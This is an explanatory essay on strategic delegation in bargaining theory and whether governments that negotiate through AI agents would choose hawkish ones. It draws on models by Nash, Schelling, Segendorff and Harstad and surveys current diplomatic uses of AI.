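# Would states that let AI agents negotiate for them choose hawkish ones?

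## Bargaining through an agent, and what makes an agent hawkish

Strategic delegation means appointing a negotiator whose aims differ from one's own in order to change how the other side behaves. Economists and political scientists developed the idea for human delegates such as ambassadors, trade ministers and union leaders. It also applies to a government that bargains through an AI agent, a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, here by exchanging proposals with the other side. Such a government must decide how uncompromising the agent should be. Whether it would choose a hawkish agent, and whether it would gain by doing so, depends on some fairly precise points about bargaining, most of which the everyday words for toughness obscure.

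Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, are negotiating a treaty to cut emissions from their power stations, and each bargains through an AI agent with written instructions. A's agent may offer to pay up to a stated amount for the cuts, but it must not reveal that amount. It must also refer any clause on inspections to the ministry and report back within thirty days. B's agent has similar instructions with different numbers.

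### The terms of the bargain

The two governments are the *principals*, because their interests are at stake and they appoint the negotiators. Each negotiator, whether a person or an AI system, is an *agent*, and the page of instructions and limits is its *mandate*.

In a numerical example, the treaty would spare each country 8 billion euros in damage a year, and the cuts would cost 6 billion a year in total. Together the countries would gain 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 billion. They agree on the cuts and bargain only over who pays. If A pays *c* billion and B pays the rest, A gains 8 − *c* and B gains 2 + *c*. Since one country can compensate the other, they can divide the surplus of 10 billion however they like.

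A side's *breakdown outcome* is what it gets if the talks fail. Here that is 0 for both sides, because without a treaty neither gains anything. A side's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would still accept. A government that cares only about the sums above would accept any share greater than 0. The *contract zone* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, so for two such governments it includes every division that gives both of them something.

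That is a wide zone, so bargaining theorists need a way to predict which deal the parties will reach. The best-known answer is the *Nash bargaining solution*, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950. It picks the deal that gives the largest product when A's gain over its breakdown outcome is multiplied by B's gain over its own. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, a split of 6 and 4 gives 24, and a split of 7 and 3 gives 21, so the prediction is 5 each. Nash derived the rule from four conditions: no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other; identically placed parties are treated alike; the units in which either side measures its gains do not affect the deal; and removing deals the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. The rule leaves out the offers and counter-offers through which people reach a deal.

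The split depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose A could sign a smaller agreement with a third country, worth 2 to A, but only if its talks with B fail. The largest product is now (6 − 2) × 4 = 16, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. A gains from having this fallback even though it never uses it.

An agent that shared its government's interests exactly would also share its reservation value. Strategic delegation relies on a difference between the two. For example, government A might itself accept anything above 0 but forbid its agent to accept less than 6. The contract zone between the two governments has not changed, but the agents can now sign only deals that give A at least 6. If B has imposed the same floor on its own agent, the agents will fail to agree on a treaty that both governments want, because the floors add up to 12 and there is only 10 to share.

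### What "hawkish" can mean

Newspapers use "hawkish" for people who want a lot, will not budge, shout, or are ready to fight. In the treaty example, most of these traits have a definite effect on A's share, and the effects differ enough that a ministry asking for "a tough agent" has not specified which traits it wants.

*Stronger preferences on the issue.* Whether an agent who cares more about the issue bargains harder depends on which part of it the agent cares about. Suppose A's agent feels the environmental damage more keenly than the government does and values the treaty's protection at 10 instead of 8. Failing to agree a treaty is then worse for the agent than for the government. The product to maximise becomes (10 − *c*)(2 + *c*), which is largest at *c* = 4, so A pays 4 instead of 3 and its true gain drops from 5 to 4. If the agent instead shares the government's view of the damage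 but minds each euro of cost a third more, the solution moves to *c* = 2 and A gains 6. A climate hawk in the usual political sense is therefore a soft bargainer over the division of costs, while an agent that resents paying bargains hard. Caring more about everything in equal proportion has no effect, because the solution does not depend on units.

*A higher reservation value.* The floor of 6 can be written into A's mandate in two ways that sound alike but produce different results. If the mandate only forbids A's agent from accepting less than 6, the agents choose the remaining deal with the largest product of gains. That deal is at the floor itself (6 × 4 = 24), so A gets 6. If the mandate instead tells A's agent to count only what exceeds 6 as a gain, the agent treats a share of 6 as no better than failure. The two agents then split only the remaining 4, so A gets 8 and B gets 2. Either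 instruction can also prevent a deal. If B has a fallback worth 5 that A didn't know about, no agreement can satisfy both the floor and B, although the two countries could still have shared a gain of 5.

An agent that is more willing to risk breakdown can win a larger share, even if it places the same value on failure as a more cautious agent. Suppose A's agent is cautious and would accept a sure 2.5 in place of an even chance of the whole 10. One simple way to represent this is to let the agent's satisfaction rise with the square root of A's share. The Nash solution then gives A only 3.3. With an agent that values gambles at their average payoff, A is back at 5, even if the mandate's list of acceptable deals stays the same.

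*Patience.* In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns making offers, and the prize shrinks with each round of delay. Suppose a gain next round is worth δ times as much as the same gain now, with a separate δ for each side. If A makes the first offer, it gets the fraction (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B) of the prize. When both δs are 0.8, A gets 5.6 of a prize worth 10. If A appoints an agent with a δ of 0.9 and B's stays at 0.8, A gets 7.1. The parties in the model settle at once because each can work out what waiting would bring. In real talks they can't, so rounds pass, and the government, not its agent, goes without a treaty in the meantime. An AI agent that can run for months at little expense is patient in this sense only if its instructions leave out what the government loses by waiting.

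*Readiness to escalate.* An agent may be willing to make failure worse for the other side. Suppose A's agent threatens a border tariff that would lower B's payoff by 4 and A's by 2 if the talks collapse. If B believes the threat, the breakdown outcomes become −2 for A and −4 for B, and the solution gives A 6. A threat that would hurt both countries by 3 leaves the split at 5 each, because the terms move in A's favor only if the threat would hurt B more than A. Readiness to escalate is a different trait from holding out, since an agent may escalate early and then settle quickly, or refuse every offer for a year without threatening anyone.

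These calculations leave out domineering behavior, such as interruptions, insults, ultimatums and large opening demands. It can still matter in practice, because the other side may take it as a sign of a high floor or may lose patience and leave. But it may have nothing to do with what the agent will finally sign.

Suppose A could send either of two agents to negotiate with B. The first thanks B's agent for every proposal, answers its questions fully and promptly, and apologises when it has to decline. But it may not accept a share below 6 out of 10, so it declines an even split eleven times, and on the last day B's government can take 4 or nothing. The second agent opens by demanding that B bear the whole cost and pay compensation. It calls B's first paper an insult and twice announces that it is leaving. But its mandate lets it sign anything better than no treaty, and it gives way as the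 deadline nears, settling for 3. A reader who scored the two transcripts for aggression would call the second agent the hawk, but A's finance ministry would rightly choose the first, because it holds out for twice the share that the second accepts.

Delegation theory deals with what an agent will accept and how long or at what risk it will hold out. It therefore covers the agent's minimum terms, the weight it gives to costs, its attitude to risk and its patience. In this theory, a *hawkish* agent holds out for better terms than its principal would, at a greater risk of no deal or of a smaller one. Thomas Schelling's argument that a delegate without the power to concede can be an asset is also about an agent's limits, not its temper. The theory covers escalation only in part, because carrying out a threat usually requires powers that a government keeps for itself, such as setting tariffs.

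This distinction matters in practice when the agent is an AI. A government can give a human delegate a floor, but it mostly has to accept the delegate's temperament. With an AI agent, it can set the floor, the attitude to risk and the tone in the same document, and it can choose among models that differ in their measured negotiating dispositions. This also makes mistakes easier. An official who writes "be firm" may get an agent that sounds firm but still concedes at the deadline. Another may write "be courteous and constructive" and assume this has made the agent flexible, when its flexibility depends on the floor set further down the page.

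### What governments use AI for in negotiation

How far the treaty example is from present practice depends on what the AI system does. An adviser gives a human negotiator information, forecasts or criticism. A drafter writes treaty text or talking points, and a person decides whether to put them forward. An autonomous bargainer sends proposals to the other side and may concede within its mandate without asking a person each time, even if a minister must still sign the result. The AI system is an agent in the sense of delegation theory only in this last case, and in the other two the agent is still a diplomat.

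AI advice is common. The US State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and was used at 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. Those figures measure general office use, so they don't show how many people consult StateChat about a negotiation. The department's generative AI was backed by $18.2 million of federal money. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* describes the aim as relieving diplomats of writing and research, much of it for the cables in which embassies report home.

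In work closer to negotiation, diplomats use AI mostly for rehearsal and research. Paul Kruchoski, a former State Department official, describes in *Leading from the Edge* (2026) a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built training tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. One officer told him of using three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, condense the cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days' work in an afternoon. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) has built an advisory bot on its oral histories of American diplomats and the department's published records. According to ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, the bot suggests strategies and helps users anticipate responses. It is still in testing.

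The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* reports on Strategic Headwinds, a project to help Western diplomats in talks on Ukraine. The Centre for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, began developing it with guidance from officials on the White House's National Security Council.

Lack of staff gives smaller delegations a different reason to be interested. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes sessions in which climate negotiators answered an AI interviewer's questions and used it to pull together their positions. Sambou Kinteh of Gambia's environment ministry said it was like having company in the room while negotiating alone. Afterwards, 91% of participants said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed, but this figure measures satisfaction, not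 the terms they later obtained. Trade negotiators have similar help with precedent. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) notes that the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific offers LEGAL TINA, a tool for searching and comparing provisions across more than 500 trade agreements.

Several of these tools bear on the quantities in the treaty example, especially the other side's reservation value, which a negotiator wants to know and the other side has strong reason to hide. *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, a May 2024 article from Harvard's Belfer Center, raised the prospect of officials practising against avatars built from their counterparts' speeches, writings and recorded calls. It added that leaders who expect a machine to predict them may restrict what it can learn or feed it misleading material. At a February 2026 panel, covered in Digital Watch's *How AI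 Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), Charlie Posniak, a research fellow at the Belfer Center, named three technical obstacles: deliberate misrepresentation, representing a strategic interaction that changes as it goes along, and defining success when many parties are involved. The third makes it hard to write a mandate, since an agent needs some statement of what counts as a good result, and governments often go into talks without an agreed one.

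The panel marked the launch of MOVE 37, a Belfer Center project on AI in diplomacy that covers research, analysis, strategy and support during live talks, including transcription and translation. The speakers agreed that human authority must stay central, but agreed less about what the tools are for. Michael McQuade, who runs the programme, spoke of AI as a source of competitive leverage. Gabriela Ramos had worked on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and some 55,000 comments. She would have welcomed help in mapping national positions but, according to Digital Watch, objected to building tools for beating the person across the table. Neither proposed letting a machine bargain, but their disagreement already involves the choice between a tough agent and an accommodating one.

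Drafting goes a step further, because text the system writes can reach the other side. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), by the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin, lists drafting bilateral agreements among the current uses of AI, along with preparing briefing books, studying counterparts' personalities and stress-testing arguments. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a serving negotiator and the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that one can put data into an AI model, ask what an agreement, for example a diplomatic one, would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more, and with better arguments. *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* ("AI helps prepare for international negotiations, Dmitriev said", 2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, adds his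 caution that nobody should rely on the models alone, that people must always check the output and that the human role is extremely important.

АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes the remark more fully and links to a report by the state news agency TASS. In that version, the second question to the model also asks how the agreement could better express Russia's concerns and resolve them. Dmitriev named no treaty or talks, and the quotation does not mention Ukraine. It is also unclear which model the envoy meant. He spoke to ПРАЙМ and other reporters about Russian models, but АПН points out that shortly before, he had described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American model.

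Under the meanings set out above, the request is less hawkish than it may sound. A draft that leans further towards Russia changes the opening proposal but not the worst deal Russia would accept, and a government can propose a one-sided text and later concede most of it. The request also has no stopping point. A negotiator can keep asking for "more" of the national position, and each new draft will be harder for the other side to accept, without anyone having decided how much risk of failure the gain is worth. With a numerical mandate, somebody at least has to choose the number. As long as a person reads each draft and decides what to send, that person can judge whether the gain is worth the risk.

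None of these accounts describes a government that lets an AI system exchange offers with another government and make concessions by itself. The closest example in Slunkin's paper is a simulation that the author expects in the future, in which a government would have two AI agents, one playing its opponent, negotiate with each other thousands of times. The agents would use data on both sides' positions and personalities, and the system would then recommend the most effective moves. Slunkin thinks negotiation will probably be the hardest part of diplomacy to hand over entirely. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in 2024, but it only delivers official statements on consular matters and does not negotiate.

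Even advocates of a larger role for AI in diplomacy stop short of letting it negotiate. The diplomat Tono Pérez-Hernández complains in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that most colleagues still use AI passively, pasting in a text and asking for a summary. Pérez-Hernández wants AI agents that monitor committees, prepare drafts and simulate how delegations would respond to new language, and estimates that three diplomats with such agents could do work that once took fifteen. People would still decide when to push and when to concede. A government that appointed an autonomous agent would give up that judgement or fix it in advance.

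The lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that no state has let an AI system bargain for it, because a foreign ministry that had done so would have good reasons to keep it secret. The technology is available, and companies already use it. Walmart uses a chatbot from the firm Pactum to renegotiate terms with its smaller suppliers; the bot began with a pilot in Canada, now works in several countries and has closed most of the negotiations it has handled, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. A retailer with many small suppliers can accept losing a deal and adjust the bot's limits for the next one. A government negotiating a treaty with a neighbour may get one attempt in a decade, so it would have to set its agent's limits with far less experience.

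## Why a state might appoint an agent tougher than itself

A government that bargains for itself can always accept less than it asks for, and the other side knows it. When A demands 6 in the treaty example, B has good reason to doubt that A would give up the treaty rather than accept 5. The economist Schelling (1956) concluded in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to accept less, provided the other side can see that the freedom is gone.

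Schelling gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer claims to have a limit of $16,000, but a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer ignores the claim. Suppose instead that the buyer is an employee whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The claim is now true, and a seller who knows this must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The board has made a *commitment*, a restriction on its own later choices that the other side believes.

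Schelling describes two ways an agent can supply a commitment. The principal can give the agent visible instructions that are hard to change, as the board did. American officials are in a similar position when they negotiate under a law that Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to amend. Or the principal can hand the matter to someone with different incentives. A driver may be unwilling to sue for compensation after an accident, but an insurance company will sue because it needs a reputation for suing when it handles later cases.

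A payoff table in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) illustrates the argument for an agent with different incentives, and it fits two governments well. B moves first and makes either a moderate or a greedy demand, and A then stands firm or gives way. If B makes a moderate demand and A stands firm, A gets 5 and B gets 3. If B makes a greedy demand, A gets 1 and B gets 5 when A gives way, while A gets 0 and B gets 2 when A stands firm. A would therefore give way to a greedy demand, so B makes one and A gets 1. But suppose A has irrevocably passed its decision to a delegate who does better by standing firm in either case. B now expects firmness, so it makes the moderate demand to get 3 rather than 2. A gets 5 and keeps 3 even after paying the delegate 2. Schelling observes that by this logic a rational government may choose an irrational agent.

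An AI agent with a fixed limit works much like the buyer's employee. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on collective behaviour, describes experiments in which delegating to autonomous agents committed participants, because they could no longer change course during the game in reaction to what others did. This committed them against their own impulses, but Schelling's argument also depends on the other side noticing the commitment and adjusting to it.

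Schelling also recognised that both sides may be able to commit. If the buyer posts a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is in the mail, there is no sale. Even if the agents always reach a deal, a government has to consider that its counterpart may also appoint a tough agent. Each principal then plays a *selection game*, in which it chooses an agent knowing that the agents will bargain afterwards. Economists have studied this game with the Nash bargaining solution, and whether mutual toughness leaves the principals worse off depends on what they are bargaining over.

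### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose A and B divide a sum of 1, with *x* going to A and 1 − *x* to B. A's negotiator values A's share at *x* to the power *a*, and B's negotiator values B's share at (1 − *x*) to the power *b*. The Nash solution maximises the product of these two values, which happens when *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), so A's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The exponents measure attitudes to risk. An exponent of 0.5 describes the cautious agent in the treaty example, and an exponent of 1 describes a risk-neutral agent.

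Two cautious governments, each with an exponent of 0.5, get half each when they bargain in person. If A sends an agent with an exponent of 1, A's share rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. B can reply with the same kind of agent, which returns each side to half. Neither government then gains by recalling its agent, since that would cut its share to a third, but neither is worse off than when they bargained in person.

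Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved the underlying result in 1979 for bargainers who represent themselves and report their own preferences, which nobody can check. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), they showed that each bargainer does best to claim the least cautious attitude to risk it can, whatever the other claims, and that two bargainers dividing a single good then split it equally. Appointing a bold agent has the same effect as claiming to be bold, with the advantage that the agent's boldness is real.

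Delegation does change the result when one government is more cautious than the other. If only A is cautious, appointing a neutral agent raises A's share from a third to a half, as in the treaty example. B can't counter by appointing a bolder negotiator, because its negotiator is already as bold as the model allows. Delegation therefore benefits the government that fears failure more, which is not the one most people would call hawkish.

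Crawford and Varian's result applies to bargainers who are at most neutral about risk. That limit is reasonable for cautious officials, but it need not apply to software. Two agents with exponents of 2 would both rather toss a coin for the whole sum than divide it evenly. A cautious government would accept a guaranteed quarter of the sum in place of that coin toss, so two cautious governments that appointed these agents would each give up half the sum for a gamble they value at a quarter of it. The total would still be 1, but both governments would bear a risk that neither wants.

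Mutual delegation can also hurt both sides when there is more than one thing to divide. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, analysed two principals who each choose a negotiator to divide two goods. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. They can never both gain, because bargaining in person would already give them the Nash solution, and no other deal is better for both.

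A small example shows how both states can lose by sending agents. Two countries are dividing fishing rights and gas. A's satisfaction is its share of the fish to the power 0.8 times its share of the gas to the power 0.2, and B has the same weights the other way round. If they negotiate in person, A gets 80% of the fish and 20% of the gas, B gets the rest, and each scores 0.606 on a scale where 1 means getting everything. Suppose A instead sends an agent that puts a weight of only 0.6 on fish and 0.4 on gas. The agent seems less eager for the fish, so B has to offer more gas to get a deal. A ends up with 75% of the fish and a third of the gas and scores 0.638, while B falls to 0.548. If both governments choose the agents that serve them best given the other's choice, each agent puts a weight of two thirds on the good its country prefers and one third on the other, and each country gets those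 same shares of the two goods. Each then scores 0.580, about 4% less than in person, because each agent has traded away too little of the good its own country wanted less.

### Paying for something both sides share

In the treaty example, the emission cuts were fixed and only the payment was negotiable. Often a treaty must also settle how much each country will do. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studied this case, where toughness on both sides can make a signed agreement worse than none.

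Each of two nations has one unit of resources. It puts a part *x* into a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions, and keeps the rest for something domestic, such as health care. The payoff to nation 1 is

θ ln(1 − *x*₁) + *x*₁ + *x*₂

and nation 2's payoff has the same form. The number θ is the weight a person gives to domestic spending. A negotiator with a high θ resents contributing and is hawkish in the sense used here. Suppose both governments have a θ of 0.2.

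Without an agreement, each government raises its contribution *x* until the benefit to itself, 1 per unit, equals the domestic cost of contributing a little more, θ/(1 − *x*). This happens at *x* = 0.8. Each government ignores the benefit to its neighbour, so both contribute less than they would jointly prefer, and each gets a payoff of 1.2781.

If the governments bargain in person, each can agree to contribute more only if the other matches the increase. Each extra unit then brings in 2 instead of 1, so both contribute 0.9 and each payoff rises to 1.3395.

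Segendorff then lets each government appoint an agent, under one of two rules for what happens if the talks fail. Under *weak delegation*, the agents only bargain, and the governments decide what to contribute after a failure. Under *strong delegation*, each agent also decides what its country contributes then, and its government has committed not to intervene.

| Arrangement | Negotiators' θ | Contribution of each country | Payoff to each government |
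|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | none appointed | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Governments bargain in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under weak delegation, each government chooses an agent a little tougher than itself, and the treaty achieves about four fifths of the possible gain. The agents are only a little tougher because appointing a tough agent doesn't give a government a threat. B can refuse to sign and still count on A's government to contribute 0.8, whichever agent A appoints. A tougher agent can reduce the extra amount A contributes above 0.8, but it then has less to offer in exchange for an extra contribution from B.

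Strong delegation removes that assurance. Suppose B bargains for itself, while A appoints an agent with a θ of 0.4 that also decides what A does if the talks fail. If they did fail, the agent would contribute only 0.6. Failure would then be worth 1.078 to B instead of 1.278, so B would accept a much worse treaty. In the Nash solution, A contributes 0.76 and B contributes 0.92, which gives A 1.393 and B 1.181. B would have rejected that treaty if A's government had kept control of what A does after failed talks, because walking away would have been worth more.

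B can do the same to A. When both governments choose the agents that serve them best, each agent has a θ of 0.5 and would contribute only 0.5 if talks failed, leaving each government with a payoff of 0.861. A treaty in which both contribute 0.75 improves on this, so the agents sign it. But without any talks, the governments would have contributed 0.8 each. The treaty avoids most of a loss that the agents made possible, and a reader who saw only the treaty would count the talks as a success.

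Segendorff compares the situation to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player has a good reason to do what leaves both worse off. The loss depends on the agents' powers as well as their preferences. A tough agent only slightly reduces the treaty's benefits if it cannot decide what happens when talks fail, but an agent with that power can leave the countries worse off than they would have been without a treaty.

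### An AI agent that can also retaliate or withdraw

Whether delegation to an AI agent is weak or strong depends on what the mandate lets the agent do if talks fail. If an agent bargains over emissions, reports an impasse and then stops, the delegation is weak, however high the minimum it will accept. If it can also suspend cuts already under way, impose a tariff or pull the country out of an existing agreement, it controls the breakdown outcome and the delegation is strong. An official could give an agent this control without noticing, for instance by letting the system that negotiates the treaty also manage the schedule of power-station closures. If the talks failed, the closures would follow the agent's priorities rather than the ministry's.

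Strong delegation also requires the government to stay out afterwards. Segendorff's example is a president whose decision the public could reverse only through mass protests that would themselves be very damaging. A government can probably switch off an AI agent more easily than that, and if the other side expected it to, strong delegation would become weak delegation again. But a withdrawal that takes effect within minutes may be over before a minister has read about it. The strength of the delegation therefore depends less on the government's formal right to overrule the agent than on whether anyone could and would use that right in time.

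Two governments that understood the table would both prefer weak delegation, but neither has a reason to adopt it alone. A companion essay, *Delegation of Bargaining and Power* (Segendorff, 1998), lets each principal decide both whom to appoint and how much say the agent has over the breakdown outcome, from none to all. Each principal gives its agent full say, because more power for a tough agent makes failure less unpleasant for that agent and more unpleasant for its counterpart, and both effects improve the terms. Suppose one government has a θ of 0.3 and the other 0.2. They choose agents with values of 0.69 and 0.58, give them full power, and both end up worse off than they would have been without talks.

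Delegation does not always leave both governments worse off. If the second government's θ is 0.9, it barely cares about the public good and has little room to appoint anyone tougher. The first government, whose θ is 0.3, then does better than if both had bargained in person. In the model, an agent can be no tougher than one who would contribute nothing. An AI agent authorised to do harm, for example by retaliating, would not face that limit, so Segendorff's numbers may understate the problem.

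Segendorff also finds that if both countries fix their agents' powers before choosing them, as a constitution might, the principals still choose agents who care less about the public good than they do. A treaty that limits AI agents' powers could therefore make tough agents less harmful, but governments would still want them. A 1991 model by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai is more hopeful, because its principals can write detailed public contracts that reward their agents for cooperative outcomes. Segendorff's principals can choose only the agent and its powers, and they must be able to see each other's choices, which hidden instructions would prevent.

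### How much depends on the shape of the costs

Segendorff acknowledges that the results depend on the chosen utility function. For example, the shared benefit could stay the same while the limit of one unit is dropped and each country's cost becomes half the square of its contribution. A's payoff would then be *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁²/2. Without an agreement, each country contributes 1 and gets 1.5. If the governments bargain in person, each contributes 2 and gets 2. Under strong delegation, each government appoints an agent that counts only 60% of the shared benefit. The agents agree that each country will contribute 1.2, and each government gets 1.68.

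With squared costs, delegation still wastes almost two thirds of the possible gain, but the treaty is better than no treaty. A tougher agent from A makes B contribute more under Segendorff's cost function, whereas with squared costs both contributions fall, B's by less than A's. A government therefore gains less from toughness, and both governments choose less extreme agents. In both versions each government still wants an agent tougher than itself, and both would do better if they bargained in person. Whether strong delegation is worse than having no talks depends on how quickly the cost of contributing rises, which a ministry would have to estimate for each issue. Weak delegation avoids this risk in both versions, because a government can always represent itself and do at least as well as it would without an agreement.

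Research on environmental treaties shows the same sensitivity. Much of it treats voters as the principal and their elected government as the agent, and uses the term *strategic voting* for choosing a government for its effect on negotiations. *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) found that voters have a reason to back candidates less green than themselves. When pollution is fully global, the elected politicians ignore the environment altogether and the treaty they negotiate achieves nothing. If the governments could not negotiate, voters might elect greener ones.

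That extreme result depends on a cost function that few people would accept for carbon emissions. Arvaniti and Habla (2020), in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, point out that Buchholz and colleagues assume each further tonne of cuts costs the same as the last, which sends emissions to infinity in the global case. In Arvaniti and Habla's model, each further tonne costs more, and the agents keep control if talks fail. Principals still appoint agents who care less about climate damage than the principals themselves do, but negotiation leads to lower total emissions than no cooperation.

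One government may end up worse off even if emissions fall. Arvaniti and Habla model a market in which two countries trade emission permits, and each government appoints an even less green agent in order to receive more money from the trade or pay less. The market benefits both governments if their damage from emissions differs by a factor of at least three, or if the countries are within a factor of 1.2 of each other in both damage and the cost of cuts. Both also benefit if one country has high damage and low costs and the other has low damage and high costs, which Arvaniti and Habla consider unlikely. Otherwise, one government may do better without the market. They conclude that non-tradable caps are often a more promising basis for a treaty because they involve no payments to fight over, even though trade would make the cuts cheaper.

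Economists disagree about what determines whether cooperation increases the supply of a public good. In a 2017 model by Antoine Loeper, it depends only on the curvature of demand for the good, not on the countries' size, efficiency or preferences. Arvaniti and Habla find that differences between countries do matter when each additional unit of the good costs more to provide than the last.

Domestic politics can add to the advantage of less green negotiators. Spycher (2026) models a two-country treaty in *Elections and Political Polarisation* and finds that green governments must moderate their aims to get a treaty ratified at home, while governments less concerned about the environment can shift more of the burden abroad. Political polarisation strengthens the effect. All of these results are theoretical, and real voters and governments may not reason as the models assume.

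### When a conciliatory agent pays

The models so far have two parties, and each needs the other's consent. Many international decisions involve more parties and do not need everyone's consent. In those cases, the others may leave out a delegate who is hard to satisfy, so a government can gain by appointing someone more enthusiastic about an agreement than it is.

*Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad, 2010) models districts or countries voting on a shared project that comes with payments between them. The delegate who takes the initiative forms a majority from those who value the project most, because they need the least compensation for supporting it. The majority then taxes everyone outside it up to some legal limit. Inside the majority, a delegate who values the project at one euro less pays one euro less. A reluctant delegate therefore gets better terms, but only if it is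 in the majority.

Suppose a country values a project at 8. Each country in the majority pays its delegate's valuation of the project minus 5, and each country outside it pays 6. With a delegate who shares its valuation, the country pays 3 and keeps 5. With a more reluctant delegate, who values the project at 7, it pays 2 and keeps 6. If the majority takes only delegates with a valuation of 7 or more, the reluctant delegate is the best choice. But if only a few votes are needed and the cut-off is 9, both delegates are left out and the country keeps only 2, whereas with an enthusiast who values the project at 9 it would pay 4 and keep 4.

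The kind of delegate a government prefers therefore depends on the voting rule. If a project needs nearly everyone's consent, almost every delegate will be in the majority, and governments prefer reluctant ones, as Schelling's argument predicts. If a small majority is enough, being left out is a serious risk, so governments lean towards enthusiasts. In a fuller draft, Harstad (2008) adds further conditions. Heavier taxes on the minority favour enthusiasts. Reluctant delegates do better when whoever forms the majority keeps most of the surplus, since membership is then worth less. They also do better when an existing coalition carries over from one issue to the next, because enthusiasm will not get a new member in.

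Harstad offers the European Union as an example. Observers often describe the Council, which tends to need unanimity or a large majority, as more attached to the status quo than the Commission and the Parliament, which decide by simple majority. This is weak evidence at best, since national ministers could be more cautious than members of the Parliament for many other reasons.

A government using the same AI agent in different forums would need to change the agent's mandate to suit each voting rule. For a bilateral treaty or a body that works by consensus, the selection game favours a high floor, meaning that the agent rejects all but good offers. If seven of twelve fishing nations can adopt quotas that bind all twelve, the same floor may leave the country outside the coalition that sets them. Under majority voting, a government can also easily mistake a tough mandate for a cautious one,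 because an agent that refuses every weak offer appears to be protecting it until the others set the quotas without it.

Countries that react to each other's policies without negotiating can also benefit from greener or softer delegates. In their review of earlier work, Arvaniti and Habla describe a model by Keisuke Hattori in which voters elect greener governments if a stricter policy in one country makes a stricter policy more attractive in the other. In Hein Roelfsema's model, strict rules at home drive polluting production abroad, and voters who care enough about the environment may choose a politician greener than themselves. That result does not hold for global pollution, such as greenhouse gases.

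Even where a tough delegate would get better terms, its toughness may hurt the government elsewhere. In a draft paper, Harstad considers countries that send their own ministers to talks that require unanimity. A minister chosen for being stubborn abroad is also stubborn at home and makes worse decisions there, so governments appoint less extreme people. This restraint is stronger when ministers make more domestic decisions. If the harm at home is great enough, governments appoint ministers who share their preferences, and the talks approve the right projects. A government that builds an AI agent for a single negotiation does not face this problem, because the agent makes no domestic decisions.

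## Whether the other side can see the choice and expect it to last

A tough agent improves its government's terms only by changing what the other side offers. In Segendorff's model, each government sees the other's agent before the bargaining starts, and neither can replace its own once talks begin. But real governments write mandates in private and can change them at any time.

### When the mandate is secret

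In the treaty example, suppose A secretly forbids its agent to accept less than 6. B's agent doesn't know about this floor, so it makes the same offers as it would to an agent without one. Katz (1991) worked out the consequences in *Game-Playing Agents*. If B offers an even split, an agent that shares A's interests accepts and A gets 5, while the agent with the secret floor refuses and A gets nothing. If B offers 7, either agent accepts. The secret floor can't raise B's offer and may lose A a deal it wanted. So whatever B plans to do, A's best secret mandate is one that has the agent do what A would have done in person. B can follow the same reasoning, so it expects a faithful agent and bargains accordingly.

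Katz proved that when contracts are secret, agents playing a game reach the same *Nash equilibria* as their principals would. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If the game has only one such equilibrium, secrecy removes both the advantage that Schelling described and the trap in which two governments both appoint tough agents and both lose.

The result requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that principal and agent feel the same way about income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that a principal writes only to motivate its agent, or to share risk with it, may also commit the agent. Similarly, a ministry might set an AI agent's floor well above the ministry's true limit because it fears that the other side could talk the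 agent into bad terms. If B knows that ministries usually leave such a margin, it will expect a high floor even without seeing it.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe other situations in which a hidden delegate helps, even though the principals could have played the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate a payment scheme or direct orders, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

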